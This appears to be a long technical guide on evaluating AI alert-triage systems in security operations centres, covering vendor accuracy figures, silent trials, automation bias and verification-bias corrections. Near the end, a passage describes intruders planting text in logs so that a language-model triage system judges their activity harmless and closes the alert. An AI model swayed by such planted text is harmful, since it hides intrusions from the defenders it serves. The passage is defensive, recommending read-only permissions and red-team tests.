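UnderDefense's *AI SOC Best Practices* (2026) requires AI accuracy above 90%, analyst overrides below 15% and false positives below 10% before the system may act on low-risk threats. The guide also requires 30 days with no critical false negatives before the final stage of autonomy. If nobody investigates closed alerts, the system will probably meet this last condition however many critical threats it misses.

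*AI SOC Analyst* describes a more useful check, a weekly review in which Tier 2 analysts examine a random 10–20% of the AI's verdicts. Engineers then adjust the prompts or rules and score the same sample again a few days later. A fresh sample would be better for the second scoring, because the changes were meant to fix the errors found in the first sample.

UnderDefense's *AI SOC Deployment Playbook* adds 5 to 15 tests of each detection before giving it more autonomy, and the company says it validates detections by simulating intrusions. Like other staged attacks, these tests don't depend on analysts' decisions, but the sample is small. At 95% confidence, a detection that passed 15 out of 15 tests could still fail up to 18% of the time, and one that passed five out of five could fail up to 45%.

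### Vendors' published figures

UnderDefense's claim of 99.3% agreement for its own product has the same weakness as the 90% rule. UnderDefense (2026) presents the comparison as a head-to-head with a human SOC team, but how much the roughly 84 disagreements matter depends on how many cases the humans escalated and which side escalated the disputed ones. If the humans escalated 5% of the 12,000 cases, or 600, positive agreement must be at least 86%. If they escalated 1%, or 120, it could be as low as 30%. A buyer can ask for the four counts in the table and calculate positive agreement exactly.

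Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Accuracy* (2025) is harder to interpret, because 99.93% is the accuracy in the title but the "benign alert closure rate" in the text, which could mean either the share of harmless alerts that the system closes or the share of its closures that are harmless. None of these three measures is sensitivity, and if one alert in 10,000 were an attack, a system that closed every alert would score above 99.93% on all three. Rapid7 says its own analysts validated the AI, so the figure may also depend on whether they were right.

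### How often analysts disagree with each other

Whether 50% positive agreement is poor depends partly on how well two analysts would agree on the same alerts. If a second analyst would have escalated only half of the alerts that the first one did, the system agrees with the first analyst as well as a colleague would.

Measured rates of disagreement between SOC analysts are very hard to find. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* describes decisions becoming less consistent under load but gives no rate. Ndichu and colleagues define a measure of how much analysts' accuracy declines over a shift, but the evidence they cite for the decline comes from interviews with analysts and reports from practitioners. They did measure their own consistency in screening titles and abstracts for their survey, and got a kappa of 0.82.

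Experts in other professions tend to have low overall consistency, according to decades of research summarised in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021). The paper also explains that organisations rarely know how consistent their own experts are, because case records usually contain one expert's decision per case and cases aren't assigned randomly. Staff on nights and weekends may see very different cases from their colleagues, so a manager can learn little about whether two people would agree by comparing their escalation rates.

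A SOC can use blind double review to measure how often analysts disagree with each other. In this kind of review, a second analyst triages an alert without knowing what the first decided. The reviewer should get the same evidence the system gets in a replay, and about as much time as analysts normally have. Otherwise the review will also measure the effect of hindsight or extra time. The SOC should assign reviewers at random, across shifts and levels of experience. Giving analysts a few of their own old alerts would also show how often they disagree with themselves.

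A random sample would contain very few escalations, so it makes sense to sample those more heavily. In the example, reviewers could look at all 100 escalated alerts and a random 900 of the 9,900 closed ones, which would take 83 hours at Erbacher's 12 alerts an hour. Suppose they escalate 70 of the 100 and 3 of the 900. Each sampled closure represents 11 in the queue, so those 3 represent about 33, and a second analyst would have escalated about 103 alerts in total. Positive agreement between analysts would then be about 70%, so the system, at 50%, would agree with the analysts noticeably less than they agree with each other. The estimate of 33 is rough because it depends on only three alerts, and the data would fit anything from about 7 to 96.

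De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a less demanding method for organisations that have only one decision per case. They train a model to predict experts' decisions, then identify which experts' past decisions most influenced each prediction. If the model is confident and many experts influenced the prediction, they infer that experts would agree on that case. If the prediction depends on one or two people, it may reflect only their habits. They tested the method on calls to a child-abuse hotline, so its value for security alerts is uncertain.

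Even complete agreement among analysts doesn't prove that they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that experts can be consistent because they share a mistaken belief, and that the records alone can't rule this out. In a SOC, all the analysts may have learned to close alerts from a certain server because it has always been noisy. They would then also close alerts caused by an intruder on that server.

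### Reviewing only the disagreements

When the system and the analysts disagree, the next step is usually adjudication, a fresh expert review to decide who was right. Adjudicators can use evidence that arrived after the original decision, but they should not know which side escalated the alert. They also need the option to answer "undetermined". The evaluator can then calculate the results twice, once counting the undetermined cases as attacks and once counting them as harmless.

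The example has 100 disagreements, few enough for adjudicators to review. The SOC would already have investigated the 50 shared escalations as part of its normal work and found 40 attacks. Suppose the adjudicators find 15 more among the disagreements, 10 that only the analysts escalated and 5 that only the system escalated. The system caught 45 of the 55 known attacks, so its sensitivity appears to be 82%.

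The alerts that both the system and the analysts closed contain another 20 attacks, but nobody has checked those alerts. With these attacks included, the system's sensitivity is 45/75, or 60%, and the analysts' sensitivity falls from 91% to 67%. The adjudicators may have judged every case correctly, but they saw only cases that the system or the analysts had found suspicious, so the original calculation left out the attacks that both missed.

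The error is worse for a system that resembles the analysts. A system that copied all their decisions would produce no disagreements to review. It would catch all 50 known attacks, so its sensitivity would appear to be 100% when the true figure was 67%. This is a concern for any system trained on the decisions of the analysts it is tested against.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new test with an old one, applies a third, better test only to the samples on which they disagree, and assumes that both tests are correct when they agree. In the example, making that assumption would mean counting all 50 shared escalations as attacks, which would give a sensitivity of 55/65, or 85%.

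Discrepant resolution can only make the new test look better. Each disagreement is first counted as an error by the new test, and the review either confirms the error or changes it to a success. Agreements are never reviewed, so they can't be changed to errors. The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, a trade newsletter's report on the 2003 draft of the FDA guidance, says the agency considered discrepant resolution inadequate by itself when the old test is imperfect. The final version kept the warning and, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA diagnostics guidance*, gave the practice special attention among the methods it called inappropriate.

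Adjudicating disagreements allows a fair comparison between the system and the analysts if someone also investigates the alerts that both escalated. The system caught 45 attacks and the analysts caught 50, a ratio of 90%. This ratio stays the same whether the alerts that both closed contain no attacks or 20, because neither caught those attacks. The result is weak in this example because the two differ on only 15 attacks, 10 caught only by the analysts and 5 only by the system. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten.

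To estimate sensitivity itself, the SOC must also investigate a sample of the alerts that both the system and the analysts closed. A quick look won't be enough, because in the example only about one in 490 of these alerts is an attack.

### AACT, a system trained on analysts' decisions

Most published triage systems have never been tested in live use. Ndichu and colleagues found field evidence for only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their survey. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports live results from a system at Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. The system closes alerts before any analyst sees them.

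To predict what an analyst would do with a new alert, AACT calculates how often analysts investigated alerts of the same category, or alerts involving the same users and machines, over the past day, week and month. It calculates these rates for the individual customer, and also calculates the category rates across all customers. A model trained on past decisions then estimates the probability that an analyst would add the alert to an investigation. If the probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert.

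Turcotte and colleagues first tested AACT on past alerts. Their dataset had 1,202,868 alerts from six months, but they removed the 728,834 that an earlier version of AACT had closed so that the model would not learn from its own decisions. Analysts had investigated about a third of the remaining 474,034. At a probability threshold of 0.5, AACT's positive agreement was 78%. With a more cautious threshold, AACT removed 34% of alerts from the queue while closing 1.5% of those that analysts had investigated.

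In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. To measure that rate, Sophos sent human analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. This is much better than checking only disagreements, because analysts review the system's closures directly. It also gives future versions some training examples decided by analysts instead of AACT.

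The 1.36% false-negative rate is hard to interpret, partly because Turcotte and colleagues do not say what it is a percentage of. A false-negative rate is normally the share of alerts needing investigation that the system closed, but a sample of closures most directly gives the share of closures that were wrong. If analysts investigated the same share of the live alerts as of the original dataset, about 13%, the first meaning implies roughly 5,800 wrongly closed alerts in six months and the second roughly 25,700. Under the second, AACT would have closed nearly 6% of the alerts that needed investigation. The sample also represented each category of alert equally, so rare categories counted for more than they do in the queue unless the team corrected for this, which they do not mention.

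The 1.36% rate was measured against what analysts did with the sampled alerts. If AACT would have closed an alert about a real attack and the analyst closed it too, that counted as a correct closure. The 1.36% is therefore a rate of disagreement with analysts, and the share of real attacks that AACT closed could be higher or lower.

Turcotte and colleagues say that the missed alerts did little harm. In all but two cases, the same security event had set off other alerts that AACT left open. They trace both exceptions to earlier alerts that analysts had labelled wrongly and AACT had learned from. Customers report most wrong labels, according to the paper, and the team corrects them before it next trains the model. But Sophos sends customers the investigations to review, so they probably have a better chance of noticing a false alarm than an attack whose alert an analyst closed.

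The team also tested AACT on recordings of staged attacks, where the true status of each alert was known. They simulated analysts who labelled every alert correctly within 16 minutes, so the system had no human mistakes to learn from. It still closed 9.0% of the attack alerts. A baseline that used only the recent share of malicious alerts in each category closed 12.4% of the attack alerts when set to remove the same number of alerts overall. The 9.0% isn't directly comparable with the live figure, because the alerts were different and the team used the standard threshold of 0.5 instead of choosing one to keep misses low.

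## Running silently alongside analysts on live cases

In shadow mode, the system triages live alerts alongside the analysts, who decide every alert as before. The analysts never see the system's verdicts and nothing acts on them, so a bad verdict does no damage. Hospitals test medical software the same way and call it a silent trial. Their results give a security team some idea of how far a good replay score can fall on live data.

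### What live alerts add to a replay

Running on live alerts removes most of the hindsight that can leak into a replay, because nobody has yet corrected the case fields, reported the attacker's addresses or published an account of the intrusion. Hindsight can still leak in through the analysts' own work. For example, if an analyst closes an alert after two minutes and the system opens it after five, the system may find the analyst's decision in the case file.

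Live data also have faults that a tidy export doesn't. A log source may run twenty minutes late, the account that reads the asset list may expire, or a supplier may rename a field. The LLM agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often closed attack alerts after empty searches, so a broken log feed could produce a long run of wrong closures. A replay on complete logs would not reveal this problem.

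Speed is easy to overlook in a replay, because the system has no deadline. Suppose a system needs four minutes per alert and can work on ten at once. It would take more than seven hours to get through the 1,101 alerts from the NCSA break-in, which arrived in under three and a half. A live run also includes recent detection rules and newly installed software, which older cases don't.

### A model that failed on its first live patients

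Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney from urine not draining properly. In many it goes away by itself, but others have an obstruction that needs surgery, and doctors may need years of scans and some painful tests to tell the two apart. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from a children's hospital in Toronto that predicts from ultrasound images whether a child will need the operation.

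On past scans the model had an AUC of 0.90, so it ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one 90% of the time. At the team's chosen threshold, its sensitivity was 92% and its specificity 69%. From August to December 2020 the clinic treated children as usual, while separate researchers ran the model on the new scans and hid the results from the clinicians. On these 523 scans the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model classed every kidney as obstructed, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

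Kwong and colleagues suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. The team first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which raised the AUC to 0.51. Blanking out one or the other raised it to 0.57 at best. Then they noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before loading them raised the AUC to 0.85, or 0.84 for a version that used neither age nor side.

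The file format therefore explains nearly all of the drop, although the paper's summary lists the three changes together. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests that comparing the two groups of patients beforehand could have saved time, but comparing the two sets of files would probably have saved more. The 95% confidence interval around the AUC of 0.50 also had no width, so the model had probably given almost every scan the same score. Anyone who plotted the scores in the first week could have seen that without waiting to learn which children needed surgery. A SOC can run a similar check by comparing the share of alerts escalated on the first day of the silent run with the share escalated in the replay.

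The 0.85 could have overstated the model's performance, because the team had found the repair by experimenting on those same scans. They retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial on 711 more, where the AUC was 0.91. Sensitivity was now 97%, but specificity was 54%, down from 69% in the original test. The model ranked kidneys as well as it ever had, but the threshold now produced a different balance of false negatives and false positives. A triage system that closes every alert below a certain score can have the same problem, so a SOC should check the threshold on live alerts as well as the ranking.

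The outcome in this trial was whether the surgeon operated, a decision that can depend on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. Hiding the predictions kept the model from influencing that decision, but the surgeons could still have been wrong.

### Other silent trials

A newer trial is closer to current triage products because it tested an LLM agent. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system built on GPT-4.1-mini that reads doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Its F1 score for detecting current side effects was 0.92 on 263 past notes, but 0.72 on 884 new notes when the team ran it silently over three months in 2025. The later score pools three kinds of label, but each kind had scored at least 0.92 on the past notes.

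Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to notes that doctors wrote years later, on different templates and about a wider range of cases. Unlike the Toronto team, they didn't test these explanations one at a time, so a simple file format problem could still account for part of the drop.

Scores don't always fall when a model moves to live cases. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, a model that predicts the results of genetic tests in blood disease had an AUC of 0.76 on past cases and 0.77 on live ones. The live sample was small, so the true live AUC could be as low as 0.66.

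A single trial can't show how common a large drop is, and neither can a review of the field, because the trials report such different things. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, found 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025 and included 75. Nearly all the papers reported technical measures such as AUC, precision and recall. Far fewer compared the system's outputs with what was clinically true of the patients in the trial, and those comparisons varied widely in thoroughness. The papers also included relatively little about how staff would work with the software. A security team could easily skip the comparison with the truth too, by scoring its silent run only against recorded decisions.

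For some medical predictions, the true outcome always becomes known. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted on admission how long each child would stay, the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, and the researchers scored 1,052 admissions month by month. Every child eventually leaves hospital, so researchers can check every prediction, but a security team may never learn whether a closed alert was malicious.

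### Shadow mode as evidence for a safety case

Hospitals in Greater Manchester used shadow mode to choose which abnormalities should move a chest X-ray to the front of the queue, so that doctors find lung cancer sooner. Their software looks for 124 kinds of abnormality. For *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran it on 13,802 X-rays at seven hospital trusts in June and July 2024, without showing its output to radiologists or clinicians.

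Two months was too short to learn which of those patients had cancer, so Bramley and colleagues measured sensitivity on a separate set of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer and used the live X-rays to measure workload. They compared three lists of abnormalities.

| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Known cancers prioritised | Live X-rays prioritised |
|---|---|---|
| 18 with the strongest link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
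| 32 chosen with clinicians' advice | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 on the high-priority list | 97.3% | 37.9% |

They chose the list of 32. The results went into the safety case, a documented argument that the software is safe to use. The hospitals needed this for local approval before switching the software on.

The same split suits a SOC, which can measure sensitivity with staged attacks and workload in the live run. If intrusions come at random and at NCSA's rate of three in 578 days, a 60-day silent run would have only about a one-in-four chance of including at least one.

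The 95.9% excludes cancers for which the original radiologist had reported no abnormality. Bramley and colleagues left these out because moving an X-ray up the queue doesn't help if the person reading it sees nothing wrong. The same restriction would matter a great deal in security, because a SOC that tested its system only on attacks its analysts had escalated would learn nothing about the ones they closed. The hospitals also chose the list using the same data that produced the scores, and Bramley and colleagues describe the result as calibration rather than independent validation.

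### Guidance still in draft

According to the review, no formal guidelines exist for medical silent trials. An international group, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), is trying to write some. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced the group and argued that hospitals use silent trials too rarely and too narrowly. A trial can also test data security, the choice of risk thresholds and how the software fits into people's work.

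Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* says the group will draw up consensus standards for "translational trials", which extend the silent trial to cover human factors, law, ethics and cost. In February 2026, the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* described the guidance as still in development. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project and co-wrote the Toronto study, calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard" and wants silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI. A security team that wants a protocol now will have to assemble its own from the published trials.

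### A protocol for a security team

The system's accounts should be able to search logs and read case histories but not close alerts, edit cases, send messages or disconnect machines. Permissions should enforce these limits, because a language model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Prompt injection means putting text in front of a model that the model then treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that an attacker may be able to make a model misuse any tool it can call. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises keeping models that process outsiders' emails away from privileged tools. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype triage agent with a separate layer that permits only read-only actions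 and logs every decision, but the prototype was tested on only six alerts.

Some actions that look read-only still have effects. Uploading a suspicious file to a public scanning site gives other people a copy, and opening a link from a phishing email can reveal to the sender that someone is investigating. The evaluator should block these actions during the run or get approval for each kind of action.

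For every alert, the system should save a time-stamped verdict before the analyst decides, in a store that analysts can't open. The simplest way to keep the analyst's work out of the system's evidence is to give it a copy of the case as it stood when the alert arrived. Verdicts that come after the analyst's decision still belong in the results, marked as late. If the evaluator drops them, the sample will lose the alerts that analysts close fastest, which are probably the easy ones.

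Analysts on shift should have no access to the system's verdicts, and the people running the system shouldn't discuss the verdicts with them. If the system escalates an alert that an analyst has closed, the alert may be a real intrusion, and ignoring it for the sake of the study would be indefensible. Someone outside the shift can review these alerts soon after the analyst records a decision, and call in the response team if necessary. The evaluator should mark any later alerts from the same incident, because by then the analysts have learned something from the system.

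The model, prompts, tools and thresholds should stay fixed for the whole run. If one has to change, the team should start a new run and report the two separately, as the Toronto team did with its two trials. The same applies when a vendor updates a model it hosts. As in a replay, the evaluator should keep the full record of each case. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the NCSC also advises watching for failed tool calls, which may mean an attacker is experimenting.

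The team should write down the conditions for stopping before the run starts. Otherwise it will have to decide whether a problem is serious while results are disappointing and a launch date is approaching. The thresholds below are examples, and each SOC would set its own from its replay.

| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The system tries to change a case or a machine | Stops the run and fixes the permissions |
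| It closes an alert from a staged attack that it escalated in the replay | Stops and finds the cause |
| It gives no verdict on more than 2% of a day's alerts | Pauses until the fault is fixed and reports the gap |
| It escalates less than half or more than twice the share it did in the replay | Checks data feeds and file formats before going on |
| Analysts turn out to have seen its verdicts | Excludes the affected alerts and reports how many there were |

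Results should be reported by alert type, with the number of cases beside each percentage. For example, the Toronto team's model had 100% sensitivity for children with both kidneys swollen, but that group contained only one obstructed scan. The team also reports that specificity exceeded 50% in every group, but their table gives 48% for swelling on the left side. A SOC should also report staged attacks separately from ordinary alerts, and each month separately, so that the average doesn't hide a feed that failed in week six.

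### When analysts can see the verdict

If analysts see the system's verdict before making their own, their decisions are no longer an independent check on it. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* describes such a workflow at Elastic, a company that sells security software. Three LLM agents examine each alert in the company's SOC and attach a verdict, a confidence score and a summary to the case. The analyst must then pick a closure reason. Elastic counts the AI as correct when its verdict matches that reason, and says the share of correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92% after it gave the agents more context.

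The two figures come from different working conditions. Elastic reports that analysts stopped reading the summaries when the agents were right only about 60% of the time. Their closure reasons were then largely their own. As the agents improved, analysts began to check the summary and close the case straight away. Some of the rise must reflect better context, because the company describes substantial changes to what the agents receive. But the analysts' growing reliance on the summaries could also raise the figure, and comparing verdicts with closure reasons can't separate the two effects.

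Elastic has since added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the notes and closes it. Each click also records a match between the AI verdict and the closure reason, and disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing.

The agents also learn from these closures. Before deciding, they receive the past 30 days of cases from the same detection rule, and one agent is instructed to treat the analyst's chosen reason as the truth. If a hurried analyst accepts a mistaken "benign" verdict on Monday, the agent will receive that verdict on Tuesday as evidence about the next alert. This isn't a flaw in a tool meant to help analysts work faster, and Elastic doesn't claim to have run a blinded trial, but the 92% isn't evidence that the system could close alerts without analysts.

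Gallifant and colleagues measured how much people's agreement increases when they can see an AI's labels. In a randomised study, 17 research staff labelled side effects in notes, some with the AI's labels on screen and some without. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Seeing the AI's labels raised agreement on severity from 0.22 to 0.85 in one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 in the other. Accuracy on severity rose much less, from 80.0% to 84.3%, and that rise could be due to chance. Accuracy improved clearly on one other task, identifying whether the doctor blamed the drug, from 86.4% to 92.8%.

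Gallifant and colleagues think people probably anchored on the AI's suggestions, but they didn't test whether this made anyone overlook the AI's mistakes. Agreement rose much more than accuracy, which improved modestly at best, so someone who saw only the agreement figures would have badly overestimated the improvement.

The invented queue of 10,000 alerts from the previous section shows how agreement can rise while detection gets worse. Analysts working alone escalated 100 alerts and caught 50 attacks, and the system matched half of those escalations. Now suppose the analysts see the system's verdicts and adopt them in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who was right. They drop 30 of the 50 alerts that only they would have escalated, losing six attacks, and pick up 30 of the 50 that only the system escalated, gaining three. They now catch 47 attacks instead of 50. They still escalate 100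 alerts, but the system matches 80 of them, so positive agreement rises from 50% to 80% even though the system hasn't changed.

If a SOC already shows the system's verdicts to its analysts, it can hide them on a random share of alerts and calculate agreement from those alerts alone. The analysts may still remember which verdict the system usually gives for a given rule, so this is a weaker test than a run with analysts who have never seen its verdicts.

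### Effects that appear only after go-live

Organisations buy triage systems to change how cases are handled, but the system's verdicts have no effect on cases during a silent run. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. They say that whether patients do better when software changes their doctors' decisions is a causal question, and answering it takes a trial in which the decisions actually change. Even after a perfect silent run, a SOC still needs to run that kind of trial, usually through a staged rollout.

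Analysts investigate as if the system didn't exist during the silent run, and their behaviour will be the first thing to change once they can see its output. They may check its escalations less carefully because it is usually right, or more carefully because each one has already passed a filter. Elastic's analysts responded to the same tool in nearly opposite ways, ignoring it when it was often wrong and closing cases in one step when it was often right. A blinded trial can't show which change to expect, because analysts don't see the system's output during the trial.

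The queue changes as well. If the system closes harmless alerts, analysts will see fewer alerts, and a larger share of them will be attacks. They will also stop seeing the ordinary logins and backups that teach a new analyst what normal looks like. If the system only reorders the queue, moving one alert forward makes others wait. In Manchester about a fifth of X-rays would go to the front, and Bramley and colleagues say that the effect on the rest needs further study. The people who write detection rules may also make them broader once extra alerts no longer take up analysts' time, and the system will then face alerts unlike those in its trial.

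Attackers have no reason to adapt to a system while its verdicts have no effect, but they do once it goes live. An intruder can then try a technique, see whether anyone responds, and repeat whatever went unnoticed. If the system uses a language model, an attacker can also plant text meant to make the model judge the activity harmless, because logs contain text that outsiders write, such as email subjects, file names and web requests. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that planted text rarely changed two models' verdicts, but it describes its own test as weak.

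The NCSC says that no product removes this risk completely, and that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. Read-only tools stop a deceived model from deleting files or disabling an account, but they don't stop a model with live authority from closing an alert, which is all an intruder who wants to stay hidden needs. During the silent run, a SOC can have its own testers plant misleading text in staged attacks and see which verdicts change. It needs to repeat the tests after go-live, because real attackers will then be able to learn from the system's responses.

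## Estimating how many attacks were wrongly closed

A silent run doesn't reveal which closed alerts were attacks, because SOCs rarely investigate alerts that nobody escalated. Medical researchers have a similar gap in their data and have published corrections for it since 1983. Their methods can help a SOC estimate how many attacks it has wrongly closed, but only if it investigates some alerts that everyone thought were harmless.

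### How selective checking distorts the results

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors use a scan to screen 500 people for cancer. Only a biopsy can settle whether someone has cancer, and doctors recommend one mainly to people whose scans look abnormal.

| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancers found |
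|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 biopsied people with cancer, a sensitivity of 91%, and normal for 35 of the 60 without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But both figures suffer from verification bias, because the doctors biopsied three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. The calculation leaves out most of the cancers that the scan missed, which makes sensitivity look too high. It also leaves out most of the people without cancer who had normal scans, which makes specificity look too low.

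In triage, an escalation corresponds to an abnormal scan and a full investigation to a biopsy. If the SOC investigates only what the system escalates, it can't find attacks that the system closed, so the system's sensitivity will always appear to be 100%. Research on policing has had the same problem. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes three studies of whether police officers could recognise drug use. Two of them ran toxicology tests only on people whom the officers had already judged to be impaired.

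During a silent run, the analysts' decisions determine which alerts get investigated, but the system's results are still biased because the system and the analysts tend to escalate the same alerts. In the invented queue of 10,000 alerts, the analysts escalated 100, of which 50 were attacks. The system escalated 40 of those 50 attacks and closed 40 of the 50 harmless alerts, so its sensitivity and specificity both appear to be 80%. Across the whole queue, which contained 75 attacks, its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 99.4%.

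### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that the people whom doctors checked are typical of everyone with the same test result. For the cancer scan, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the share of checked people who had cancer, separately for each scan result. This is 50 of 75 (67%) for abnormal scans and 5 of 40 (12.5%) for normal ones.
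2. Apply each share to everyone with that result. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans.
3. Recalculate sensitivity from these totals. The scan detected 67 of about 117 cancers, or 57%.

The same method raises specificity from 58% to 91%. The uncorrected figures suggest that the scan rarely misses cancer but raises many false alarms, while the corrected ones suggest that it misses many cancers but raises few false alarms.

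The correction can also greatly change estimates from real data. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, apply it to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom then had the definitive examination of their arteries. The correction lowers estimated sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9% and raises estimated specificity from 14% to 59%.

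Each alert gets two decisions, the system's and the analyst's, so there are four combinations to correct for. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) corrects for the eight combinations of three prostate cancer tests. In the table below, the SOC has investigated every alert that the system or the analyst escalated and a random 500 of the 9,850 that both closed.

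| | Alerts | Investigated | Attacks found | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both escalated | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the analysts escalated | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the system escalated | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Both closed | 9,850 | 500 | 1 | 19.7 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 | 56 | 74.7 |

The one attack among the 500 sampled alerts represents an estimated 9,850 / 500 = 19.7 attacks among all the alerts that both the system and the analysts closed. The system escalated 45 of an estimated 74.7 attacks, so its sensitivity is about 60%. The analysts' sensitivity is about 67%. If the sampled attack were counted as only one attack, the system would appear to have caught 45 of 56, or 80%.

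### When the checked cases aren't typical

The correction works only if, within each combination of decisions, an attack is no more likely to be investigated than a harmless alert. Choosing the 500 at random ensures this. Closed alerts that a SOC has reopened are a poor substitute for a random sample, because a SOC usually reopens an alert when something suspicious has turned up since.

Suppose the SOC reopened 100 of the 9,850 alerts after complaints from users or further alerts, and found that five were attacks. The correction would apply that 5% to all 9,850 and estimate 493 hidden attacks and a sensitivity of 8%, when the system's true sensitivity is 60%. If the SOC had instead reopened the 100 alerts easiest to explain, it would probably have found no attacks, and the estimated sensitivity would have been 82%.

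Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Zhou that drops this assumption, but the evaluator must specify how much more likely a real case was to be checked. If attacks were ten times as likely as harmless alerts to be reopened, the five attacks would imply about 52 hidden ones and a sensitivity of 42%. If attacks were 25 times as likely, the estimates would be about 21 hidden attacks and a sensitivity of 59%. The SOC cannot learn the right multiple from the reopened alerts, so it can only report a range.

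Other methods use a statistical model to estimate from the data how disease and checking are related. One of these puts the heart scan's sensitivity at 71%, compared with 82% from Begg and Greenes. The two methods use the same patients but make different assumptions about the ones nobody checked. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* found 48 methods of correcting for missing verification, so an evaluator could easily keep trying methods until one gave a flattering answer. It's safer to choose the method before seeing the results, and safer still to pick the sample at random.

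### When checks find very few missed cases

Even when the assumption holds, the correction can be very unreliable. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected sensitivity of 57% depends on five cancers found among the 40 people who had biopsies after a normal scan. It would be 77% with two cancers, 87% with one, and 100% with none.

They tested how much this matters by simulating a study of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease, using a test with a true AUC of 0.75. They kept the true disease status of about 10% of the patients, mostly those with high scores, and hid the rest. They then applied the correction, and repeated the whole simulation 2,000 times. The corrected AUC averaged 0.758, close to the true value, but 95% of the individual results were spread between 0.577 and 0.860. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

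Checking 60% of the patients narrowed the range to 0.713 to 0.786. Cronin and Vickers then kept the share at 60% but arranged the checks so that almost none fell on patients with low scores. The range widened again, to 0.552 to 0.819, and the confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. How reliable the correction was therefore depended on how many missed cases the checks found, and a large number of checks didn't help if nearly all of them were on high-scoring patients.

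In published medical studies, a single missed case can greatly change the corrected sensitivity. One study of a self-administered test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because none of the women examined after a negative test had the disease. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one such case would have reduced it to 70%. By contrast, a heart study with 32 known missed cases had a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which would have changed by only about three points if there had been 25 or 40 missed cases instead.

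Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate confidence intervals, doesn't solve the problem. It draws repeated samples from the study's own data, so if the data contain no missed cases, neither will the samples. Every sample then gives a sensitivity of 100%, and the interval has no width.

In Day and colleagues' study, the estimated sensitivity of the MRI scan depended heavily on one man's biopsy. Of the 403 men, 221 tested negative on all three prostate cancer tests, and only one of those 221 had a biopsy. He was chosen because a computer system had spotted a possible lesion on his scan, not at random. The biopsy evidently found no significant cancer, so the correction treated the other 220 as having none. If it had found one, the correction would have treated all 221 as having cancer, and the estimated sensitivity would have fallen from 88% to about 7%. Day and colleagues note that the usual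 advice is to biopsy a random sample of men who test negative.

A security queue is normally in the same position. In the running example, the estimated sensitivity for the same system and queue depends on how many of the 20 hidden attacks an audit of 500 alerts happens to find. The audit has about a 35% chance of finding none, which would give an estimate of 82%. It has a 38% chance of finding one, which would give 60%, and a 27% chance of finding two or more, which would give 48% or less.

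### Auditing a random sample of closed alerts

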